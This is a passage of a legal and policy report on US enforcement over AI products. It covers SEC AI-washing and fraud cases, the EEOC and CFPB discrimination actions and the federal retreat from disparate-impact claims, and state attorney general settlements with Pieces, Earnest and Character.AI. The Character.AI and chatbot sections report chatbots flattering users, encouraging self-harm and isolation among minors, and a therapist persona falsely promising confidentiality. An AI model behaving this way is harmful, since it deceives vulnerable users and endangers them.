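| Global Predictions (2024) | Censure, $175,000 penalty, no further violations | Removed advertisements, hired a consultant, trained staff | No adequate compliance procedures |
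| Rimar Capital (2024) | Censure of the adviser; penalties of $250,000 for Liptz and $60,000 for Boro; industry ban for Liptz, who may reapply after five years | Offset $213,611 for Liptz's personal spending, with interest, against money the firms owed Liptz | None |
| Presto (2025) | No further violations | Corrected its disclosures | No process for reviewing filings and nobody responsible for them |

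The Rimar and Presto orders do not require the firms to set up any particular control, and the SEC's announcement (2024) of the other two settlements mentions no such requirement. The FTC's order against Workado, by contrast, specified which test records the company must keep. The SEC did ban further violations of its rules on procedures, but of the three firms it faulted under those rules, only Global Predictions still had to follow them when it settled. DLA Piper (2025) notes that Presto avoided a penalty, a monitor and a compliance consultant. The SEC cited the company's finances, remedial acts and cooperation.

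### Fraud charges against founders

In June 2024, the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, an AI hiring start-up, with lying to investors about its revenue and number of job candidates. When an investor became suspicious, the founder allegedly supplied falsified bank statements and forged contracts. Federal prosecutors filed a criminal securities fraud case on the same day as the SEC's charges, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Files AI-Washing Enforcement Action Against AI-Based Start-Up Founder* (2024). The SEC asked for a fine, the return of the proceeds and a ban on the founder serving as a company officer or director.

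*The First Real Test*, a 2026 review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the fullest account of Nate, a shopping app. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help. The government alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that call-center workers in the Philippines, and later in Romania, placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and gave investors' orders priority so that the service would look seamless. In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger for fraud, and prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty.

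Another founder, the former chief executive of the advertising technology firm Kubient, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The SEC had alleged that the company told investors its AI had caught far more advertising fraud than rival products, although it had analyzed no real data. Prosecutors have also charged AI company executives in cases for which Quinn Emanuel's review lists no matching SEC case, most recently in April 2026 over the finances of a business automation company.

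An approval process would not have stopped someone forging bank statements. The threat of prison may have more effect on executives who are tempted to exaggerate, because documenting the evidence for their claims also protects them.

### The SEC's current approach

The SEC has continued to pursue false AI claims since the administration changed in January 2025. That February it replaced its crypto and cyber unit with one that expressly covers AI fraud. David Woodcock, the director of enforcement, describes the agency's approach as "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in securities offerings, accounting and disclosure.

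The SEC's 2026 cases include schemes that used AI only to lure investors. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reported in September that hundreds of small investors had lost more than $15 million to fake AI trading schemes. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, described an SEC lawsuit over a platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. Its operators impersonated advisers at real financial firms and offered AI trading signals that never existed. Like the FTC's business-opportunity cases, these cases offer no controls for a legitimate company to adopt.

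Woodcock's comments to Reuters in October 2026 are more relevant to listed companies. He said the agency is examining what AI companies tell investors and could act on inaccurate statements about business risks, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. He did not name any companies. Nonbinding staff guidance from June 2024 already called for a "reasonable basis" for claims about AI's prospects, and in December 2025 an advisory committee issued nonbinding recommendations that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it.

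The agency may be less willing to punish weak procedures alone. In its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) criticized $2.3 billion in penalties it had imposed under earlier leadership on firms that failed to preserve business messages sent outside approved systems. Those cases did not depend on a firm having misled an investor. The present Commission would therefore probably hesitate to charge an adviser that had no process for reviewing AI claims but had made no false ones. However, Nicodemus (2026) suggested in *By creating a new AI and exams position, SEC may be ramping* that a new SEC post covering AI and examinations could be a sign of more advertising cases.

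### How to review claims about AI

The cases suggest a four-step process for reviewing claims, though only part of it comes from the orders. For example, a company might advertise its drive-through system as "95 percent automated".

To list its claims about an AI system, a company collects everything it has said about the system in filings, investor presentations, websites, emails and social media. No SEC order in these cases requires such a list, but Delphia's case shows why a company needs one. Delphia corrected its brochure and then repeated the same claim elsewhere. Mayer Brown recommends that advisers scrutinize material containing terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", and searching for those terms would also quickly find most of the claims.

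Each claim needs a record that supports it. Advisers registered with the SEC already have this duty under the Marketing Rule, and Quinn Emanuel recommends that other companies also have a reasonable basis for their statements and take special care with verifiable figures. For the 95 percent claim, the record should state who measured the rate, which version of the product they tested, and what counted as human intervention. Answering those questions at Presto would have revealed the workers abroad and shown that the earlier figures came from the supplier and that Presto had not verified them.

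Approving AI claims is the step with the firmest basis in the SEC's findings, since the agency faulted Delphia for unclear approval duties and Presto for making nobody responsible. Neither finding requires the approver to be a lawyer. Mayer Brown recommends involving legal and compliance staff but warns that they can't review a claim effectively unless they understand the technology. An engineer should therefore confirm the figure before a lawyer approves the wording. The approver also needs some independence, because Liptz approved marketing at Rimar that he had an interest in exaggerating.

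**Rechecking claims after product changes.** A new model, a different supplier or a larger human workforce can make an accurate claim false. When Presto moved from its supplier's technology to its own, it kept claiming that the product eliminated human order taking, although it now employed people to enter the orders. The SEC did not order Presto to recheck its claims after product changes. Mayer Brown advises compliance staff to keep learning as the technology and its uses change, which comes close to recommending such checks. A simple check would link each claim to a product version and require a review of the claim before engineers could release a new version.

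As in the FTC's deception cases, a company can fix its disclosures without improving its product. Presto could do so by admitting that people entered the orders, without automating any more of them.

### Relevance to large companies

Some lawyers see little new in these cases. JD Supra's *SEC Marketing Rule* calls the Delphia and Global Predictions settlements "garden variety inaccurate disclosure cases". Quinn Emanuel treats the AI cases as a continuation of earlier ones involving Theranos, the blood-testing company, and Nikola, the truck maker, which paid $125 million over misleading claims about its vehicles. On this view, a large company with experienced securities lawyers already knows not to lie about its products.

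The targets' small size supports the objection. Delphia managed about $187 million in the United States, Rimar had one employee and Presto was in financial trouble. Delphia's penalty was less than 0.3 percent of the roughly $80 million it had raised from investors. A penalty of that size would have little effect on a bank or a large software company, which may worry more about private securities class actions over AI statements.

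The objection holds for Joonko, Nate and the fake trading platforms, but a respectable company could more easily make Presto's mistakes. The SEC charged Presto under a provision that requires only negligence. Many large companies build products on licensed models, and their marketing staff might describe these products as the company's own technology. They also publish performance figures whose definitions outsiders could misread. Large issuers usually have a committee that reviews their filings, so the practical lesson for them is just to send AI claims in presentations and press releases through the same review and to ask engineers what the numbers mean.

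Companies still don't know how much human help they can use before it becomes misleading to call a product automated. Settlements have not resolved this question. Quinn Emanuel identifies Saniger's case as the first AI disclosure case heading for trial, with a status conference set for November 5, 2026. Even a conviction might not resolve it, because the government alleges that Nate automated almost nothing. A product like Presto's later version, which completed about 30 percent of orders without a person entering them, is harder to judge.

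## Discrimination cases and the federal retreat from unequal-effects claims

Most of the FTC's and SEC's AI cases concern companies' statements, while the EEOC and CFPB focus more on companies' decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Cases from the EEOC and CFPB could therefore push companies to test their AI systems, but the two agencies settled very few AI cases and relied mostly on guidance. Since January 2025, the EEOC has withdrawn its AI guidance, and both agencies have largely abandoned claims over unintentional discrimination.

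### The iTutorGroup settlement

iTutorGroup recruited tutors in the United States to teach students in China. In May 2022 the EEOC sued the company under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US EEOC's first settlement in AI hiring discrimination* (2023), the agency counted 200 qualified American applicants who lost out this way.

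iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled in August 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among the rejected applicants. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*, the consent decree required the company to adopt new anti-discrimination policies, circulate an internal memo, hold several training sessions and notify the EEOC of any discrimination complaint. It also had to invite the people it had allegedly rejected for their age in March and April 2020 to apply again. According to JD Supra, the policies had to cover at least eleven topics, an outside trainer had to run the sessions, and the EEOC would monitor the company for five years.

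These terms would suit almost any hiring discrimination case, and none of them requires iTutorGroup to test its software for bias. They may also have changed little in practice, because the EEOC said the company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. AI Law Wiki's *ITutorGroup EEOC Settlement* reports that the decree lasts five years, or three years from the date the company resumes recruiting there. iTutorGroup could avoid most of the burden by not hiring tutors in the United States, just as Rite Aid could by not using face recognition.

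The case was easy to prove because someone had written the age limits into the software. According to Legal Dive, one applicant gave her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later she submitted the same application with a later birth date, and the company offered her an interview. She needed no statistics or access to the code to show that her age had caused the rejection.

Bias that a model learns from data is much harder to find. Suppose an employer trains a model on the records of its past hires, who were mostly young. Nobody enters an age limit, and the engineers may delete birth dates from the data. The model could still learn to mark down applicants who graduated long ago or have had many jobs. Changing the birth date on an application, as the iTutorGroup applicant did, would then make no difference. Finding the bias would require comparing results across many applicants,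 and only the employer or its software supplier has those records. The employer could also truthfully say that it never meant to reject anyone for being old.

Employers therefore learned little from the settlement beyond a rule that most of them already knew. JD Supra expected the broad terms to embolden the EEOC, but the agency does not appear to have settled a case over learned bias before its policy changed. A private job applicant filed the best-known lawsuit on that subject, *Mobley v. Workday*.

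### Hello Digit and the duty to explain credit denials

Hello Digit's app used an algorithm to analyze customers' checking accounts, calculate how much they could afford to save, and transfer that money automatically. According to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*, the company advertised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and promised to reimburse customers if it caused an overdraft. The tool routinely caused overdrafts. The CFPB also accused the company of failing to reimburse customers as promised and of keeping some of the interest that should have gone to them.

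The Bureau's order of August 10, 2022 required Hello Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 in redress, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022). The penalty was about forty times the minimum redress and larger than any payment in the FTC's AI-washing settlements. A penalty that size gives a small financial technology company reason to compare its algorithm's error rate with its advertising. But the Bureau charged Hello Digit with deception, not discrimination, so the case has the same limit as the FTC's advertising orders.

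The duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give reasons for refusing credit affects far more companies, because it applies whenever a lender turns someone down. The Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B. In a May 2022 circular, the Bureau stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons and can't excuse themselves by saying their models are too complicated to understand. In a second circular, in September 2023, it stated that lenders may not pick the nearest reason listed in the Bureau's sample notice if it isn't the real one. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

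To give specific reasons for denying credit, a lender has to build a system that connects each decision to its causes. If an applicant is denied a car loan because of a model's score, the lender must work out which inputs lowered the score, usually by comparing it with a typical approved applicant's score and dividing the difference among the inputs. It then has to describe those inputs in language the applicant can understand. A variable that combines card balances and card limits might become "your balances are high compared with your credit limits". Under Regulation B, it is not enough to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

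The lender also needs to check that the reasons in the notice are true. Engineers can change the input that the notice cites and see whether the model's decision changes. This can be difficult when inputs move together, as income and length of employment often do, because different methods of dividing the score among inputs may then attribute the decision to different ones. A lender that can't get consistent results has a reason to drop some inputs or use a simpler model.

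The Bureau doesn't appear to have brought a public case against any lender for failing to explain an AI model's refusal. Besides iTutorGroup, the most prominent federal discrimination case over algorithms is the Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements. Lenders that built systems for explaining refusals were therefore probably responding to Regulation B, the circulars and, for banks, their examiners, rather than to enforcement actions.

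### How to measure unequal effects

Discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when iTutorGroup allegedly rejected people because of their age. Disparate impact is discrimination shown by the unequal effects of a practice, without proof of intent. Benesch cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court found that a prison's minimum height and weight for guards unlawfully excluded women, even though the prison applied the same minimum to everyone. Disparate impact is the more useful theory for learned bias because a model has no intentions and its owner may not know what it has learned.

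The usual measure of unequal effects starts with each group's selection rate, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Suppose an employer uses software to choose which of 650 applicants from two groups get an interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 250 |
| Offered an interview | 200 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 36% |

Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of unequal impact, so the software fails the test. Selecting ten more people from group B would have raised that group's rate to 40 percent and the ratio to 0.8.

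The ratio can mislead when the numbers are small, so analysts usually run a statistical test as well. If the software had selected 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 9 of 25 from group B, the rates would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap. With 650 applicants, the gap is about three and a half times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The ratio can also obscure a large difference in failure rates when nearly everyone succeeds. A lender that approves 98 percent of one group and 95 percent of another has a ratio of 0.97 but refuses the second group two and a half times as often.

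Failing the four-fifths test doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The company can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need, such as predicting who will do the job well, but it can still lose if another method would meet that need with less unequal results. For lenders, the Regulation B commentary set out this standard of legitimate need and less unequal alternatives until 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change.

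This legal test gives companies a reason to adopt two AI controls, periodic testing and a search for less discriminatory models. Periodic testing is useful because selection rates can shift when the applicants change or engineers update the model. As an example of the search, suppose the employer finds that its software marks down applicants for gaps in their employment, and that these gaps poorly predict job performance. It trains a second model without that input, and the new model selects 188 people from group A and 102 from group B for interviews. The total is still 290, but the ratio rises to 0.87. If the second model predicts performance as well as the first, the employer will find it hard to justify keeping the first. The employer may not instead lower the pass mark for group B, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

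Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, except for certain loans such as mortgages, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Specialist firms and nonprofits sell or provide the necessary tools. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes its FairLens platform, where companies can test a lending model and compare techniques for reducing unequal effects. Companies that want to keep their model secret can test a stand-in that behaves like it.

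### The federal retreat

The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, shortly after President Trump returned to office, including a May 2023 document on applying the four-fifths rule to hiring software. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency also removed a May 2022 document on keeping AI tools within the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to Seyfarth, the EEOC has also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists. The job cuts may have a longer effect than the deletions, because a later administration could restore the documents quickly but would need to recruit experts before it could prove that a model discriminates.

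On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate impact liability (Drabic, 2025, *EEOC Mandates End to Enforcement of Disparate Impact Claims*). The order couldn't repeal those laws. Congress wrote the disparate impact test for employment into Title VII in 1991, so employers remained liable even though the federal government no longer wanted to pursue them.

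The EEOC followed with an internal memo on September 15, 2025, telling staff to close every pending charge that rested only on disparate impact by September 30, with limited exceptions. Staff then had until October 31 to issue letters giving the workers 90 days to sue for themselves (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges*, 2025). Charges that also alleged intentional discrimination could continue (Mondaq, *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*). Paretti (2025), in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, thought it reasonably certain that the agency would file no disparate impact lawsuits of its own.

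The right to sue is a poor substitute for an EEOC investigation when the employer uses AI. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues. A rejected applicant usually knows only about their own rejection, and must persuade a judge that the case is plausible before seeing how the software treated other applicants.

The retreat then moved from employment to housing and credit. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation. The CFPB had proposed its own change to Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026. The agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

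Under the amended Regulation B, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact claims. The rule still prohibits using a neutral-looking criterion that stands in for a protected characteristic, but only if the lender designed or applied it with the intention of favoring or disfavoring a group. A lender would therefore break the rule if it chose postal codes to avoid Black borrowers, but not if its model found the same pattern without anyone intending it.

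Another change affects the models used to decide who sees a credit offer. Regulation B's ban on discouraging people from applying for credit used to cover "acts or practices" but now covers only words and images. The Bureau acknowledged that lenders might leave some groups out of their advertising campaigns as a result. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs.

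The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and two lawsuits seek to overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27 but, according to NCLC, did not ask for temporary relief while the case continued. Elena Babinecz, who once managed the Bureau's rulemaking under the Act, told American Banker that the suit would be hard to win, though she also thought the Bureau should have spent more time on the comments (*CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*). The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

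### The arguments for and against

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the Bureau concluded this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The Bureau also pointed out that the Supreme Court has never held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate impact claims, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) explains.

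Critics reply that the same phrase appears in Title VII, under which the Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The Senate report on the 1976 version of the credit law cited *Griggs*. Federal regulators allowed disparate impact claims from 1977 onward, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

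The text of the credit law favors the Bureau. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing in 2015, it relied on a clause about actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and Title VII has a comparable clause about adverse effects. The credit law has no such clause. Critics have the stronger argument from history, since Congress knew how regulators read the law and left it alone for decades. Judges will decide for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. They could also strike down the rule on other grounds. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the Bureau allowed too little time for comments, 32 days that included Thanksgiving, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully.

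The Bureau also argues that disparate impact liability encourages lenders to balance their results by race, which may be unconstitutional. The mortgage industry similarly claims that a new New Jersey rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The plaintiffs in the CFPB case answer that the Bureau found no example of racial balancing in fifty years. They cite changes that lenders made because of disparate impact, such as new policies on non-taxable income, and argue that a lender can approve one creditworthy borrower without refusing another.

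That answer works better for lending than for hiring. In the interview example, the second model selected the same number of people as the first, so twelve interviews went to people from group B instead of group A. Unlike a quota, though, the second model applies one standard to everybody. The constitutional worry is more serious if a company chooses between models mainly by their racial results, and less serious if it removes an input that had little value.

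The Bureau also suggested that fear of liability may stop lenders from adopting policies that would give more people credit. The plaintiffs say it offered no examples. They quote a trade group, whose members include Chime, Plaid and Upstart, as telling the Bureau that disparate impact liability promotes a "pro-innovation framework" for preventing discrimination. Lenders that use new kinds of data have some reason to like the disparate impact test, since it lets them show that their models treat people fairly.

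The plaintiffs cite concerns raised in comments by the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as a sign that lenders may stop voluntarily looking for unequal effects, because the Bureau might treat any attempt to fix them as intentional discrimination. If so, the rule would discourage testing as well as remove a reason for it, since a lender that tested its model, found a gap and switched to a fairer version would have created a record that officials could use against it. Two of the plaintiffs, the testing firms BLDS and SolasAI, allege that clients have already cut their spending, although both firms need to show a loss in order to sue.

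The amended Regulation B keeps the notice and record-keeping requirements, so lenders must still explain their refusals. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and workers can bring them under Title VII. Many states also have their own laws. On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance stating that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Massachusetts had already settled with the student lender Earnest over its AI lending model. A lender that uses one model nationwide therefore still has a legal reason to test it for unequal effects, as long as it does business in a state that recognizes such claims.

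## What state attorneys general have obtained

State consumer protection acts still let attorneys general use the legal theories that federal agencies have narrowed or dropped, and many allow penalties for a first offense. In Texas the maximum is $10,000 per violation, according to National Law Review. If a court there counted each copy of a misleading brochure sent to 500 customers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million.

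In August 2026, a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement with Meta (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) estimates that this agreement and a separate one with Texas could cost Meta about $18 billion and require many changes to Facebook and Instagram. The cases concerned social media, but AI companies with young users face the same officials and similar laws.

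Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which encourages cases that the public cares about and can understand. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time" in an interview for Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Elected officials also benefit from announcing a settlement even if it changes little, so the settlement's terms are a better guide to what a state obtained than the press release.

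### Pieces Technologies and hospital AI

On September 18, 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces, a Dallas company that sells software for summarizing patients' conditions and drafting clinical notes. Texas had investigated Pieces under a data privacy and security initiative it began that June. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), such claims led four major Texas hospitals to give Pieces their patients' data.

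When Pieces publishes an accuracy figure, it must now either disclose the "meaning or definition" of the measure (quoted in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024) and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The definition matters because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean a severe error in about one note in 5,000 if Pieces counted errors per sentence and a typical note had 20 sentences.

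A rate that low is also hard to prove. Reviewers who checked 300,000 outputs and found no severe errors could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. If they checked 10,000 and found none, they could rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. A hospital that knew how many outputs Pieces had checked could do this calculation itself.

Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, and which misuses make errors more likely. It must disclose limitations that are known or "reasonably knowable", including risks to patients. Unlike the FTC's orders on advertising claims, this duty applies even if Pieces advertises no accuracy figure. It also gives Pieces a reason to look for failures, because the company could not excuse an omission on the grounds that it never ran an obvious test. But the settlement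 doesn't require any particular test.

Pieces paid nothing. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which in its view concerned only how it reported hallucination rates. That view is hard to reconcile with the agreement's duty to disclose risks to patients. The state called the advertised figures only "likely inaccurate", so the case does not establish how often the software made mistakes. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces says it can ask the state to end it after one.

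### Earnest Operations and student loans

Earnest mainly makes and refinances private student loans. In the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which made it more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. The state also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card and never tested its models for disparate impact. According to the state, Earnest designed a later model to replicate the refinancing decisions, which could have carried the same faults into a new product.

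Massachusetts also alleged that employees picked the reasons given in refusal letters from a drop-down menu that omitted several education factors used by the models. If the software failed to produce a reason, an employee allegedly had to supply one without knowing why the model had refused the applicant. The CFPB had warned about this practice but had not acted against it.

Earnest's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

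The most specific practices at issue ended well before Massachusetts announced the settlement on July 10, 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest stopped using the college default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017 and ended the automatic rejections on June 30, 2023. Underwriters could freely override the models until 2018. The settlement gives no start date for the investigation. The investigation may have prompted the 2023 change, but it probably came too late to explain the one in 2017. The duties to test and document models are therefore more likely than the bans to have changed what Earnest does.

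| Type of control | Pieces must | Earnest must |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | Explain its accuracy figures or have an auditor support them | Check that the reasons in refusal letters are accurate |
| Testing before release | No duty | Test lending models every year, and set events, such as a new or updated model, that call for extra tests |
| Naming responsible people | No duty | Appoint an oversight team with a chair, and someone responsible for automatic rejection rules |
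| Monitoring and incident response | Tell customers about known risks and misuses | Keep records of decisions for four years and let staff report bias without reprisal |
| Limits on the product | No duty | Stop using college default rates and school rank, and stop automatically rejecting people without green cards |

Earnest must also keep an inventory of every lending model, with its training data, settings, dates of use and fair lending test results. For each application, Earnest must keep the model's prediction and, if it made the loan, the repayment history. With those records, Earnest could check whether its predictions are equally accurate for different groups of borrowers.

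These terms cover all five types of control and apply to the company's main business. Rite Aid could avoid most of its testing duties by giving up face recognition, but Earnest would have to stop lending or stop using models to avoid its duties. Earnest must report on its compliance every year for three years after an initial review, and the state can request the underlying data on Massachusetts customers. The settlement allows an outside reviewer but does not require one. Earnest paid $2.5 million and denied the allegations.

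In *No AI Law?* (2025), Metrey, a lawyer at Hudson Cook, called the settlement a roadmap for governing automated lending, but other states may need to change the legal argument. Massachusetts alleged that using the college default rate broke federal credit law and therefore state law, and the CFPB has since removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Massachusetts also called the practice unfair in itself, and a state could make that argument without relying on the federal rule.

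### Letters to chatbot makers

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other AI companies to demand better quality control and other safeguards for chatbots. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) reports that the coalition cited cases of self-harm, violence and mental health crises. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that the letter went to more than a dozen companies and concerned delusional outputs and sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear.

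Such a letter has no legal force, but a chatbot company that had received it would struggle to deny knowing about the risks it described. That could matter in a later enforcement action. Massachusetts, for example, alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair.

### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. The events below begin with the first widely reported lawsuit over a user's death and end with the first lawsuit by a state.

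| Date | Outside pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company | |
| December 2024 | Texas opened investigations of Character.AI and fourteen other companies | Said it had recently announced parental controls |
| September 2025 | The FTC requested information for its study of companion chatbots | |
| October 2025 | Lawsuits and investigations continued | Announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18 |
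| January 2026 | Kentucky sued on January 8 | Agreed with Google to settle the mother's lawsuit |

The private lawsuit helped prompt the state investigations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that Illinois and several other states began investigating after the lawsuit. Character.AI also faced pressure from business partners. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Disney demanded that the company remove Disney characters because of the danger to children and to Disney's reputation.

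Kentucky accused Character.AI of encouraging suicide, self-injury and isolation among young users. It asked for civil penalties and a court order against what the complaint calls "dangerous technology" (The Record, *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*). Character.AI replied that it had already removed open-ended chats for American minors and had been talking to the state for months (Route Fifty, *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*, 2026).

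The main product change therefore came more than two months before any state sued over chatbot harm. State investigations may have contributed, since Texas had been investigating for about ten months by then, but their effect can't be separated from that of the private lawsuits. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026), the company added more measures in 2026, including stronger monitoring of conversations and mental health resources for users who mention suicide. By July, Pennsylvania had also brought an action against Character.AI. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) links that action to a wider effort against AI products that pose as licensed professionals.

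### The sale of Character.AI's user chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bankruptcy weakens the threat of a penalty, because a state can usually continue its case but has to wait with the other creditors for any money. The states tried to influence the sale instead.

On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court, objecting that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, so a future owner could reverse them. The Earnest settlement, by contrast, binds the company's successors. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the notice also described a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

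The states' early results were poor. They and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for a privacy ombudsman, but the judge did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On November 6, Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions on user data.

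On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before. The proposed deal covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and put no limits on how the buyer could use or resell them. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm, Octave Advisors.

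Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The states had objected less than two weeks before, so this is the best evidence in the Character.AI case that state action changed the company's plans. Heavy press coverage may also have helped, and a buyer might not have wanted the legal risk of holding children's chats anyway.

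The states have not obtained everything they asked for. Adults' chats will go to the buyer, although the coalition wanted to protect those that today's adults wrote as minors. An exclusion based on a user's current age could miss those chats, along with the chats of children who gave a false age at sign-up. The buyer has committed to keeping the company's safety and privacy standards, but only the sale terms or a court order would make that commitment enforceable. The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026.

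### xAI and sexual images

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, marketed a "spicy mode" for explicit content in its Grok models. In the weeks around New Year 2026, the press reported that people were using Grok to "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. One analysis found that more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing.

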